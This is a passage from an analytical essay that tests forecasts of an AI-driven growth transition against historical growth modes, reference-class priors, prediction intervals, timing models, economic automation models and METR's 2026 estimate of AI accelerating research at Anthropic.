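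The computer is a better comparison for AI, and it counts against the forecast. Computing power has doubled every few years for decades, yet world output took 19 years to double after 2000, so a sector can grow extremely fast without making the rest of the economy grow at the same rate.

Someone who expects a fourth transition can answer that AI might replace human inventors, which no other general-purpose technology has done. That may well be right, but anyone who argues this way is relying on the particulars of AI and no longer on the outside view.

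### Accelerations that faded

Hanson's series includes only the accelerations that lasted. The sociologist Jack Goldstone (2002) gave the name "efflorescence" to a sharp rise in population, income and invention that later dies away, and he found examples in many societies before the industrial revolution.

Song China is the most striking case. By the eleventh century it had printed books, paper money, large cities and furnaces that burned coke. The historian Robert Hartwell estimated that iron output per head rose sixfold between 806 and 1078, which means it doubled about every 105 years. In Hanson's model, the farming economy of that time doubled every 909 years. Later historians have questioned Hartwell's figures, but few doubt that a boom occurred and then ended. In the seventeenth century the Dutch Republic had the highest incomes in Europe, along with advanced shipping, finance and farming.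 Its growth then slowed for more than a century, and Britain overtook it.

These episodes don't appear as modes in Hanson's models. The Dutch boom was too small. About two million of the world's roughly 550 million people lived in the republic in 1650. Even if they produced twice the world average per head, they would have accounted for only about 0.7 percent of world output, which is less than the average error of Hanson's fit. The Song boom was big enough to matter, since nearly a third of the world's people lived in China, but it was too brief. In the atlas behind De Long's figures, world population rises from 265 million in 1000 to 320 million in 1100, fast enough to double in under 370 years. But it reaches only 360 million in 1200 and is slightly lower in 1400. In a model with constant growth under farming, all of this is noise around the trend.

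Leaving out the failures has little effect on estimates of how large a completed transition will be, but a great effect on estimates of whether a promising start will become one. If four booms faded and two became new modes, a new boom would have one chance in three of becoming a mode. If ten faded, it would have one chance in six. Nobody knows how many booms faded, because historians disagree about what counts as a boom and records from before about the year 1000 are too poor to show most of them.

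More recent data include far more cases. Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers (2014) studied episodes since 1950 in which a country grew by more than 6 percent a year. Half of these episodes lasted nine years or less, and growth usually fell back towards the world average. This is only weak evidence about a change at the technological frontier, since many of these countries were catching up with richer ones, and catching up has to end. But it does show that a decade of unusually fast growth is a poor sign that a new growth mode has begun.

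These are the main candidates, with what each implies about the next big change:

| Class | Number of cases | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth transitions | 2 or 3 | An economy that doubles in weeks |
| Beliefs in a coming new world | Very many, but taw gave no list | Almost no chance of a break |
| Predictions of unprecedented events | Nobody has counted | Unknown |
| Origins of life and of human design | 2 | A bigger break than cautious people expect, with no number |
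| General-purpose technologies | 24 | About 1 chance in 12 of a new mode |
| Booms, including those that faded | 2 that lasted, an unknown number that didn't | Faster growth that usually fades |

Some of these forecasts are compatible. Hanson's class gives an estimate of how large a transition would be if one happened, and the classes of technologies and booms are evidence about how likely one is. Someone could accept a doubling time of weeks as the best guess for the next growth mode and still think that AI will probably not start one.

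### Using several classes at once

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy is the most detailed attempt to use several reference classes together. Davidson estimated the probability that researchers would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of 2036, defining AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. He deliberately ignored what AI systems could already do and used only how long researchers had been trying to build AGI and the fact that they had not yet succeeded.

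He treated each year since 1956, when the field began, as a trial that might have succeeded. If the first trial has a probability of 1/N, then in his preferred version the probability after n failures is

1 / (N + n)

With N at 300 and 64 failures by the end of 2020, the chance of success in 2021 is 1 in 364. The chance of at least one success from 2021 through 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2 percent. Laplace's rule sets N at 2, which gives 20 percent for the same period. Davidson rejected it because nobody in 1956 should have given the first year of research an even chance of success.

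The result depends mainly on N, and Davidson used four reference classes to choose it. The last column follows from his formula:

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI, 2021 to 2036 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambitious technology that a scientific field is trying to build | More than 1/3000; best guesses 1/300 to 1/50 | More than 0.5%; best guesses 4% to 12% |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Less than 1/100, or less than 1/300 | Less than 9%, or less than 4% |
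| Technology that transforms work and society | Less than 1/130 | Less than 8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6% |

Davidson found the scientific fields most informative. The 11 successes he listed took a median of 75 years, but he admitted that the list was biased towards fields that had succeeded. The mathematical conjectures had the best data, but he considered them the least like AGI. This is Reichenbach's dilemma again, a choice between good statistics and relevance.

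The class of transforming technologies is the closest to Hanson's. It rests on two past events, presumably the farming and industrial revolutions. Two events in twelve thousand years would suggest a chance of about 1 in 6,000 a year. Davidson instead assumed that the chance in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress, which is much faster now, and so arrived at 1 in 130. The estimate therefore differs by a factor of 46 depending on whether one counts years or progress.

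Davidson had no formula for combining the four classes, so he judged that N should be between 100 and 1,000 and took 300 as his central figure. He then varied what counts as a trial, using researchers' work and computing power as well as calendar years, and gave each version a starting weight. He reduced the weight of versions that made the failures up to 2020 more surprising. His final estimate was 8 percent, with a range from 1 to 18 percent. Much has happened in AI since then that his method excludes by design, so the estimate is now less important than the method.

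The reweighting can have a large effect. In an example from *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI Timelines*, someone starts by giving a 20 percent probability to AGI being impossible and 80 percent to Laplace's rule. Laplace's rule makes early success very likely, so 64 years of failure raise the probability that AGI is impossible to over 90 percent.

A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines* thought the approach useless because research has no clear "first trial" from whose probability we could infer anything about later ones. Someone replied that this assumption makes little difference and that the result depends mostly on the reference classes. That is probably true, but it means the answer is only as reliable as the choice of classes.

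The same method would help less with growth transitions, because evidence arrives too slowly to correct a bad choice of weights. Suppose, for illustration, that Hanson's class implies a 50 percent chance of a new mode within a century, the general-purpose technologies 8 percent, and taw's prophecies 1 percent. Weights of 60, 30 and 10 percent give an average of about 33 percent, while weights of 10, 60 and 30 percent give about 10 percent. If a century then passed with no new mode, the 60 percent weight on Hanson's class would fall only to 44 percent.

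The legal scholar Edward Cheng proposed in 2009 that courts choose a reference class as statisticians choose a model, by rewarding a good fit and penalising complexity. His method needs enough cases to show which classes predict well, and two or three growth transitions are too few. In the discussion under *Arguing against having probabilistic beliefs about events which are unprecedented*, one participant suggests giving a range of probabilities instead of a single number, with a wider range when there is less precedent. In the example above, that would mean reporting a chance of 10 to 33 percent without averaging any further, and widening the range if other weights seemed just as reasonable.

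## Calculating what two or three transitions can predict

Even if the growth modes are real and past transitions are the right cases to compare with the future, it is still an open question whether another transition will come, when it will come and how large it will be. Hanson's doubling time of weeks is an estimate of size only. Each question needs its own calculation, and all the calculations rest on an assumption that statisticians call exchangeability.

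### Why the order must not matter

Cases are exchangeable if their order carries no information. When someone draws balls at random from an urn, the sequence black, white, white is exactly as probable as white, white, black. In symbols, the probability of a set of values stays the same however one shuffles them:

P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₃, x₁, x₂) = P(x₂, x₃, x₁), and so on

For growth transitions, exchangeability has to cover the jump that hasn't happened yet. Before seeing any sizes, someone who accepts it would think the next jump no more likely to be the largest than the jump to farming or the jump to industry. If there is reason to expect the next jump to be larger or smaller than the earlier ones, their average is the wrong forecast.

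Fortini and Petrone (2024) explain in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* that exchangeability is different from independence. Past jumps help predict the next one only because all the jumps share the same unknown distribution. Someone who already knew the distribution of jump sizes would learn nothing about the next jump from the earlier ones. Hanson assumed a single unchanging distribution, which implies exchangeability.

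Bruno de Finetti, the Italian statistician who developed the idea of exchangeability, saw it as a personal judgment that presupposes knowledge of the situation, according to *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016). On this view, being unable to think of a relevant difference between the farming revolution and the next transition is not enough reason to treat them as exchangeable.

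A forecaster can relax the exchangeability assumption by first adjusting for known differences between cases. According to *Six Statistical Senses* (2022), the usual practice is to treat only the remaining uncertainty about the future as exchangeable with the past. An insurer with thousands of customers can adjust for age and smoking, but with three transitions, one or two adjustments would use up all the data. De Finetti also studied partial exchangeability, in which cases fall into types and are exchangeable only with others of the same type. If the jump from animal brains to hunting is a different type of event from the two economic jumps, only two cases are left to forecast from.

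The data are a weak test of the assumption, so a trend strong enough to ruin the forecast could easily go unnoticed. Hanson's era lengths of 16, 8.9 and 7.6 doublings get shorter each time, but three exchangeable numbers would be in decreasing order one time in six. In the sum of exponentials, the two smallest of the four jumps came last, which would also happen one time in six if the jumps were exchangeable.

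### How large the next jump would be

Exchangeability alone implies that each of the four jumps, the three past ones and the next, is equally likely to be the largest, and likewise the smallest. The next jump therefore has a 25 percent chance of being larger than all three past jumps, a 25 percent chance of being smaller, and a 50 percent chance of falling between the smallest and largest of them, 7.2 and 7.9. So even if everything else in Hanson's argument is right, his range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks has only a 50 percent chance of containing the next doubling time. With two past jumps, the chance falls to one in three.

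To get a range that should contain the next jump 95 percent of the time, one has to assume a shape for the distribution. The standard choice is the normal distribution, or bell curve. NIST's *PREDICTION LIMITS*, a guide from the American standards institute, gives the formula, which for a single new case is

average ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of past cases and s is their standard deviation, a measure of how far they typically lie from their average. Inside the square root, the 1 accounts for variation in the new case, and the 1/n accounts for error in the estimated average. This is a prediction interval, and it stays wide even with unlimited data if the cases vary. A thousand rolls of a die show that the average is close to 3.5, but the next roll can still be anything from 1 to 6.

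The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, according to a theorem in the University of Maryland's *The prediction interval formulas for the next observation from a normal distribution* (2005). For a large sample, t is 1.96. Purdue University's *Critical Values for Student’s t-Distribution* gives 4.303 for three cases and 12.706 for two. The multiplier is larger for small samples because a few numbers can be close together by chance, which makes s a poor guide to the true scatter.

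For jumps of 7.3, 7.9 and 7.2, the steps are:

1. The average is 22.4 / 3 = 7.47.
2. The jumps differ from it by −0.17, 0.43 and −0.27. The squares of these differences add up to 0.287. Dividing by n − 1 = 2 and taking the square root gives s = 0.379.
3. Multiplying by √(1 + 1/3) = 1.155 gives 0.437.
4. Multiplying by 4.303 gives 1.88.
5. The interval is 7.47 ± 1.88, or 5.59 to 9.35.
6. Since 2^5.59 is about 48 and 2^9.35 about 650, the next mode should grow 48 to 650 times faster than industry.

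Given industry's fitted doubling time of 6.3 years, the economy would then take between three and a half days and seven weeks to double. This range is several times wider than Hanson's, but it is still a definite forecast of extremely fast growth.

The calculation uses jump sizes, which are logarithms, to avoid predicting negative speed-ups, which make no sense. The same formula gives a range from −101 to 462 when applied directly to the ratios of successive doubling times (152, 246 and 144). NIST's program also has an option to take logarithms first and convert back at the end.

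The table repeats the calculation for other choices of jumps. It also gives 80 percent intervals, which use smaller values of t from the same Purdue table:

| Jumps used | s | 80% interval for the speed-up | 95% interval for the speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7.3, 7.9, 7.2 (CES model) | 0.38 | 100 to 310 | 48 to 650 |
| 7.9, 7.2 (brains left out) | 0.49 | 51 to 680 | 0.9 to 39,000 |
| 7.3, 7.9, 5.5 (observed growth for industry) | 1.25 | 18 to 790 | 1.6 to 9,000 |
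| 7.2, 8.1, 3.9, 1.9 (sum of exponentials) | 2.88 | 1 to 1,500 | 0.03 to 48,000 |
| 10.6, 4.6, 7.2 (hunting era a tenth as long) | 3.01 | 1.9 to 17,000 | 0.006 to 5.6 million |

Leaving out the brain era hardly changes the scatter, but it triples t. The 95 percent interval then runs from a slight slowdown to an economy that doubles every 85 minutes. A slowdown can't be a growth transition, so one could reasonably cut off the bottom of the interval, but that wouldn't lower the top. The precision of the first interval therefore depends on the brain era, the case that least resembles economic growth.

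The third row keeps three cases but replaces the fitted doubling time of 6.3 years with today's observed figure of about 20 years. The jump from farming's 909 years is then 5.5 halvings instead of 7.2, which more than triples the scatter. Starting from 20 years, the next doubling time could be anything from 20 hours to 12 years, and at the slow end the economy would grow by less than 6 percent a year. The middle of the forecast moves much less, from about two weeks to about nine weeks. Using the observed figure therefore weakens Hanson's claim to precision much more than his central estimate.

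In the sum of exponentials, a fourth case lowers t, but the jumps differ so much that the interval is still very wide. The last row uses a shorter hunting era, because Erdil noted that the era may have begun around 200,000 BC and been only a tenth as long as Hanson assumed. Its doubling time would then also be a tenth as long, making the jump into hunting 3.3 halvings larger and the jump out of it 3.3 halvings smaller. The formula treats its inputs as exact, so none of the intervals accounts for this kind of uncertainty.

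There is also no way to check that jump sizes follow a bell curve. NIST describes the formula as fairly robust to other distributions unless a sample is small, and it counts a single new case being forecast as a small sample. The "95 percent" is therefore only approximate.

### When it would come

Hanson's dates for the next transition assume that eras contain similar amounts of growth. They depend on which earlier era he took as the guide and on how he measured its growth:

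| What he assumed would repeat | Dates from the human eras | Date from the brain era |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doublings of world output, sum of exponentials | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 |
| Doublings of world output, CES model | 1976, 1996 | 2072 |
| The largest mode's own doublings, CES model | 2067, 2075 | 2120 |

Three of the ten dates had passed when he published them in 2000. Five of the other seven fall before 2100, which fits his statement that a transition was likely within a century. But the ten dates reuse the same few eras, so they are not ten separate pieces of evidence. In the middle row, the only date that has not yet passed is the one based on animal brains.

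The dates in the last row also depend on growth speeding up. At 6.3 years per doubling from 2020, an era of 7.6 doublings, like farming, would end in about 2020 + 7.6 × 6.3 = 2068, within a year of Hanson's date. If each doubling instead takes 19 years, as the latest one did, the same era would end in 2164, and an era with as many doublings as hunting would end in 2189.

In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson counted nine doublings for hunting, seven for farming and ten so far for industry. If eras have similar lengths, he wrote, "we seem already overdue for another transition". The conclusion depends on eras having a typical length. If an era's chance of ending stayed the same however long it had lasted, like a radioactive atom's chance of decaying, it would never be overdue.

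Erdil's timing calculation in 2022 treated eras like atoms. He assumed that the number of doublings in an era follows an exponential distribution, so that the era has the same chance of ending, λ, in each small step of growth. The value of λ is unknown. His evidence was that hunting ended after 8.9 doublings, that farming ended after 7.5 and that industry has lasted at least 10. For a given λ, the probability of this evidence is proportional to

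λe^(−8.9λ) × λe^(−7.5λ) × e^(−10λ) = λ²e^(−26.4λ)

The factor for industry has no λ in front because that era hasn't ended.

A Bayesian calculation also needs a prior, which describes what someone believes about λ before seeing the evidence. Erdil used the Jeffreys prior, which is proportional to 1/λ. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, show that this prior has a useful property, which is that the answer doesn't depend on the units of measurement. Multiplying the prior by the evidence gives λe^(−26.4λ). The chance of the era lasting x more doublings is e^(−xλ) for each λ, and averaging over the possible values of λ gives

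∫ λe^(−(26.4 + x)λ) dλ / ∫ λe^(−26.4λ) dλ = (26.4 / (26.4 + x))²

The chance of a transition within x doublings is 1 minus this. For two doublings, 26.4/28.4 is 0.930 and its square is 0.864, so the chance is 14 percent. For five doublings it is 29 percent. Five doublings take about 95 years at the recent pace, so the model puts the chance of a transition within a century, which Hanson had called likely, at less than one in three.

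In this model, the longer an era lasts without a transition, the less likely one is to come soon. When the industrial era began, the chance of a transition within its first two doublings was 21 percent. After ten doublings without a transition, the chance of one within the next two is 14 percent, because the long wait suggests a low λ.

The exponential distribution is a questionable choice. Two eras drawn from it would be as close in length as 8.9 and 7.5 only about 9 percent of the time, which hints that eras have a typical length. But the industrial era has already outlasted both, which is some evidence against a typical length. Erdil also tried a gamma distribution, which allows for a typical length, and got slightly more pessimistic results.

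His other main alternative, the Pareto distribution, made more difference. It has a heavy tail, meaning that it gives very long eras a much higher probability. The calculation is the same except that one adds 1 to each length and takes the natural logarithm, so 8.9, 7.5 and 10 become 2.29, 2.14 and 2.40, which add up to 6.83. The chance of a transition within x doublings is then

1 − (6.83 / (6.83 + ln((11 + x)/11)))²

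| Further doublings | Years, at 19 per doubling | Exponential | Pareto |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 19 | 7% | 3% |
| 2 | 38 | 14% | 5% |
| 5 | 95 | 29% | 10% |
| 10 | 190 | 47% | 17% |

The exponential version reaches 50 percent after 11 more doublings. The Pareto version takes about 175, by which time output would have grown by a factor of more than 10^52. Erdil preferred the exponential because the Pareto distribution's heavy tail gives so much weight to eras that are probably physically impossible. That is a good reason to reject the Pareto's long-range forecasts, but it doesn't show that the exponential is right about the next century.

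The prediction also depends on the prior. Sevilla and Erdil give the chance of no events in a further time t, after S events in time T, as (1 + t/T)^(−S). With S = 2 and T = 26.4, this is the formula above. When the observation period is fixed in advance, however, they recommend adding one imaginary event so that the formula still works when nothing has happened yet. This raises S from 2 to 3 here, and the chance of a transition rises to 20 percent within two doublings and 41 percent within five. They warn that this version forecasts events too soon if there is reason to expect a long wait. The same evidence can therefore put the chance of a transition within five doublings anywhere from 10 to 41 percent, depending on which of these reasonable assumptions one makes.

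### Whether it will come

All these timing models assume that the industrial era will eventually end in another transition, so the calculated chance approaches 100 percent as x grows. They leave out the possibility that growth continues at today's rate until it meets a limit, or slows and never recovers. For someone who thinks there is a 60 percent chance that this era will end in a transition, Erdil's 29 percent chance within five doublings is multiplied by 0.6, which gives about 17 percent.

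It is tempting to get that 60 percent, or some better number, from the record itself. Laplace's rule of succession seems made for the job. After Bayes's own work, it is the oldest Bayesian account of reasoning from repeated instances, according to Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession*. If something has happened in all m cases so far, the chance that it happens in the next is

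(m + 1) / (m + 2)

The rule assumes that the cases are exchangeable and that, before any evidence, every value of the success probability p is equally likely. The chance of m successes in a row is p^m, and averaging p with each value weighted by p^m gives the formula. A faster era followed both hunting and farming, so the rule gives a 3/4 chance that one will follow industry. Counting the growth of brains as an earlier era adds a third success and raises the chance to 4/5.

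Laplace imagined an endless series of trials, but his answer also holds if growth can speed up only a few more times before it reaches physical limits. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) describes how, in 1918, the philosopher C. D. Broad worked through the case of an urn with a limited number of balls and found the same answer however many balls the urn held.

The main problem is how the cases were selected. We call hunting and farming past eras because faster eras followed them. An era with no faster successor would still be the present era, so it could never be listed as a failure. Every past era on the list is therefore a success, whether transitions are nearly inevitable or very rare. Sevilla and Erdil make the same point about lists of disasters that begin with the first recorded one. That first disaster was certain to be in the data, so it carries no information, and they leave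 it out of the count.

If both successes were certain to be on the list, the probability of seeing them there is 1 for every value of p, instead of p². The evidence then leaves the prior unchanged, and the chance of another transition is 1/2, the same as the rule gives with no cases.

This correction may go too far, because hunting might have continued forever, and the fact that it didn't is some evidence that growth modes tend to give way to faster ones. Someone who had decided in advance to follow humanity from two million BC could fairly count farming and industry as successes. But nobody made that plan, and everyone who compares growth modes lives after the industrial revolution, so 3/4 is best seen as an upper limit on what the rule can support.

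Laplace's rule is for people who know how often something has happened but nothing about why, and he did not expect anyone who knew more to rely on it. His famous example was the sunrise. Assuming the sun had risen every day for five thousand years, he put the odds that it would rise tomorrow at 1,826,214 to 1. Zabell points out that critics often omit the next sentence, in which Laplace said the odds were far greater for anyone who understood what governs the days and seasons.

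### Forecasting the industrial revolution

A hindcast applies a forecasting method to an event that has already happened, using only earlier cases. A hindcast of industrial growth starts with farming's doubling time of 909 years and applies each of the two jumps that came before industry. A jump of 7.3 divides the doubling time by about 158, and a jump of 7.9 divides it by about 239. The industrial economy should therefore double every 3.8 to 5.8 years, or grow by 13 to 20 percent a year.

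The CES model's fitted doubling time is 6.3 years, just outside this range. Compared with that figure, the hindcast did very well, since it predicted a speed-up of more than a hundredfold and missed by little. But the world economy has never doubled that fast. The observed doubling times are 15 and 19 years, between 2.6 and 5 times as long as predicted.

A forecaster who had used the t formula would have been less precise. Jumps of 7.3 and 7.9 give a 95 percent interval of 1.0 to 14.2 for the next jump, which corresponds to an industrial doubling time between two and a half weeks and 455 years. That interval includes both the fitted and the observed values, but it would also include almost any change that could be called an industrial revolution. The 80 percent interval for the doubling time is 1.5 to 14 years, which narrowly excludes the observed values.

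The same exercise for the jump to farming can use only one earlier jump, from brains to hunting. Dividing hunting's doubling time of 224,000 years by that jump's factor of 158 gives a predicted doubling time of 1,400 years for farming, compared with the fitted 909. That is a good result, but one earlier case isn't enough to calculate an interval.

Timing would have been much harder to forecast. If farming had lasted 8.9 doublings, as hunting did, instead of 7.6, it would have continued for another 1.3 doublings. That error looks small on Hanson's scale, but at farming's growth rate it amounts to almost 1,200 years.

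## Checking whether AI supplies a cause for faster growth

A forecaster in 1700 who applied Hanson's method could have estimated how much faster the next economy would grow, but could not have used it to identify coal, steam or factories as the cause. Economists who study AI start with the cause. They ask what limits growth now, whether AI could remove that limit, and how fast the economy would then grow. They mostly use data from recent decades, so their answers depend little on estimates of the population in 10,000 BC.

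### How automation could make growth accelerate

An economy can spend part of its output on machines and research, which raise output and leave more to spend the next year. This feedback has not made growth accelerate in rich countries, because extra machines add less and less without extra people to work them, and new ideas keep getting harder to find. FAI's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a sceptical essay from an American think tank, quotes an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per head growing at a constant rate.

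Higher output no longer increases one input, labour. In Kremer's feedback loop, more output led to more people, who produced more ideas. The loop stopped working when richer families began to have fewer children, which Davidson (2021) dates to about 1880 in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*. He argues that AI that could do human work would restore the loop, because a growing economy can build more computers and run more AI workers on them, some producing goods and others doing research.

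Whether growth then accelerates depends on whether these gains outweigh the rising difficulty of new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reduce the question to one condition:

β + λ/φ > 1

Here β measures how strongly output responds to the things output can buy. It is 1 if doubling all the machines and AI workers doubles output. λ measures how much research speeds up when spending on it rises, and φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology improves. The ratio λ/φ is roughly the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research spending rises by 1 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu use 0.32 for this ratio, taken from Bloom's figures for the American economy.

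To see why the sum has to exceed 1, suppose that spending on machines and on research both double. Output eventually rises by a factor of 2 raised to the power of the sum:

| β | Sum | Output after both inputs double | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 (machines alone, as now) | 0.62 | 1.5-fold | Feedback fades |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 1.9-fold | Feedback fades |
| 0.9 | 1.22 | 2.3-fold | Growth accelerates |
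| 1.0 (AI replaces all labour) | 1.32 | 2.5-fold | Growth accelerates |

When β is 0.9, output rises by a larger percentage than the spending that produced it, so the next round of spending can rise by a larger percentage too. When β is 0.6, each round adds a smaller percentage than the one before. The break-even value is 0.68. If machines account for 0.3 of production and labour for 0.7, AI would have to take over a little more than half of labour's share to reach that value. It would also have to do research, because the formula holds only if money can buy more research without more human researchers.

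FAI objects that models of this kind behave completely differently on either side of a threshold, so a small error in one number can turn steady growth into an explosion. The return of 0.32 also describes research by people at today's scale. FAI expects it to fall towards zero as AI researchers multiply, unless there is a major technological breakthrough. If it fell to 0.1, β would have to exceed 0.9 to cross the threshold, and if it fell to zero, even full automation would only reach the threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu are right that acceleration doesn't require one exact value of β, but nobody has measured β or the return in an economy where AI does most of the work.

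### What an AI worker would have to cost

Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument doesn't require new ideas. Even if technology stands still and an AI worker is only as productive as the average American worker, the economy can grow quickly as long as AI workers are cheap enough to build.

They start from an estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second, or about 3 × 10^22 a year. At the computing prices of the time, hardware for that much work cost about $15,000. In their model, growth passes 30 percent a year if the cost per worker is below

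$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that people save and invest. At $15,000, s has to be at least 20 percent, which is ordinary for a Western country. At $50,000 it would have to be 46 percent, and at $150,000 people would have to invest everything they produced. The weak point is the assumption that software can match the brain's efficiency. A system that needed ten times as much computing as the brain would have cost $150,000 at those prices.

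Their third argument concerns a temporary burst of growth. If AI took over many tasks within a few years, output would rise quickly to a higher level, even if growth then slowed. If AI multiplied output by five over 20 years, growth would average 8.4 percent a year, more than double its recent pace, and during that time the economy would look as if it had entered a new mode.

### The tasks that remain

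These arguments all assume that machines can easily replace people. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) shows that much depends on this assumption, because computing will transform growth only if the economy can shift towards it and away from everything that improves slowly. Information can't replace food, and production also needs energy and materials.

The CES formula that Hanson used to join growth modes can also combine computing with labour. Suppose the two start equal, then computing capital grows a thousandfold while labour stays fixed. If the power *a* in the formula is 0.2, output rises 96-fold. If *a* is −0.25, output rises only 8-fold, and no amount of further computing could raise it above 16 times its starting level. The elasticity of substitution is 1.25 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. When it is above 1, the faster-growing input gradually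 comes to dominate the economy, but when it is below 1, the slower-growing input limits growth.

Nordhaus simulated an economy in which the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour was 1.25 and computing capital improved by 10 percent a year. Growth changed little for decades, then exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. But the evidence he reviewed put the elasticity too close to 1 to tell whether it was above or below it.

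In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) thinks the slow inputs will matter a great deal, because production, like a chain, is limited by its weakest link. People now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they aren't 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what to calculate. Jobs also consist of many tasks. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, but Jones points out that there are now more radiologists and that they earn more, since they do more than read scans.

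Suppose a product takes ten hours of work spread over several tasks, none of which can be skipped. If AI takes over tasks that need five of those hours and does them almost instantly, the same workforce can make twice as much. For the workforce to make ten times as much, AI has to take over nine hours, and for a hundred times as much, all but six minutes. Most of the gain is therefore delayed until AI takes over the last few tasks. Nordhaus makes a similar point about pilots. Going from two in a cockpit to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none means that pilots no longer limit output at all.

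Jones therefore doesn't rule out an explosion. He and his colleague Tonetti built a model in which automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation, calibrated it to historical data, and ran it to 2160. He summarizes the result as "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!"

Erdil and Besiroglu had reviewed nine objections of this kind in 2023, including regulation, scarce land and energy, and people's preference for goods and services provided by other people. Their main complaint was that critics rarely give numbers. Arguing that energy will limit growth does little to counter a forecast of 30 percent a year without evidence that the limit is below 30 percent. Jones's model partly meets that complaint, because it produces a growth path that others can check. Erdil and Besiroglu thought governments could prevent explosive growth through regulation, but that this would probably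 require lasting global cooperation. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and warned against holding that estimate confidently.

A different problem, according to FAI, is that rapid gains in one industry may not produce rapid gains in the whole economy. A pizzeria that keeps getting more productive will eventually run out of people who want more pizza. Customers will turn to hamburgers, and better ways of making pizza may not help with making those. FAI predicts that AI will bring a succession of surges in individual industries, which together will produce a dramatic but temporary acceleration in economic growth.

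### Whether, when and how large

The models and the historical series answer different parts of the question well:

| Question | Historical series | Models of AI and growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will growth jump again? | At most about a 3 in 4 chance | About even this century (Erdil and Besiroglu); 30 percent given advanced enough AI (Davidson) |
| When? | If a jump is coming, a 10 to 41 percent chance within about 95 years | Depends on when AI can replace most labour; gains may then take decades (Jones) |
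| How large? | 48 to 650 times faster on Hanson's preferred model | More than 30 percent a year, with no fixed upper figure |

The two sides differ most on how large the jump in growth would be. Davidson, like Erdil and Besiroglu, counts growth as explosive when world output rises by more than 30 percent a year. At that rate the economy doubles in about 2.6 years, roughly seven times as fast as its latest doubling. In Hanson's units that is a jump of 2.8, compared with 7.2 to 7.9 for the jumps in his CES model. A forecast of explosive growth could therefore be correct even if the economy never came close to doubling in weeks.

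Growth might pass 30 percent and keep rising. By Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, with β at 1, the growth rate doubles with about every three doublings of output. Cutting output's doubling time from 19 years to two weeks takes nine halvings, which would require about 28 doublings of output, or growth of some 270 million-fold.

Some simple accounting shows how different that economy would have to be. If machines and buildings are to grow as fast as output, then each year

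value of capital ÷ yearly output = share of output invested ÷ growth rate

At Hanson's doubling time of 2.3 weeks, an economy that invested a fifth of its output could accumulate capital worth only about four and a half days of output. At 30 percent growth a year, the figure is about nine months. Erdil and Besiroglu put the American capital stock at $70 trillion, which is between two and three years of output. Growth of 30 percent therefore needs equipment perhaps three times as productive for its price as today's, while Hanson's doubling time needs equipment that pays for itself within days. Economics does not rule out such equipment, but replacing human workers with AI would not by itself produce it.

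Neither approach helps much with timing. The models describe what happens once AI can do most human work, but the date has to come from people who study AI. Most economists outside this debate expect no break in the growth trend. In the largest survey that Davidson found, every expert thought it 90 percent likely that income per head would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average to 2100. The experts were shown growth data for 1900 to 2000 and were not asked about AI, so their answers reveal little about what they would say if they had considered these models.

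Some of this theory is not fully independent of the series. Davidson's loop of output, people and ideas is also meant to explain the long acceleration that Hanson divided into modes, so anyone who doubts the early data has some reason to doubt the loop. The calculation about the cost of an AI worker doesn't depend on that data.

### Measuring AI's effect on AI research

If AI is going to speed up research in general, the effect should appear first inside the companies that build it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 looking for this effect at Anthropic, a leading AI developer. METR examined benchmark results, computing use, staff numbers and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

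METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's best estimate from one index of benchmarks was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when the index includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the change. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025.

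Outsiders can't fully check this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A doubling of progress implies a much larger change in the researchers' own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from it:

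1. Models improve through better software and through more computing power for training. If computing power grew no faster than before, software must have improved about two to three times as fast.
2. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own time. If the two matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of the labour put in. Progress two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour.
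3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the figure today must be higher still, perhaps ten.

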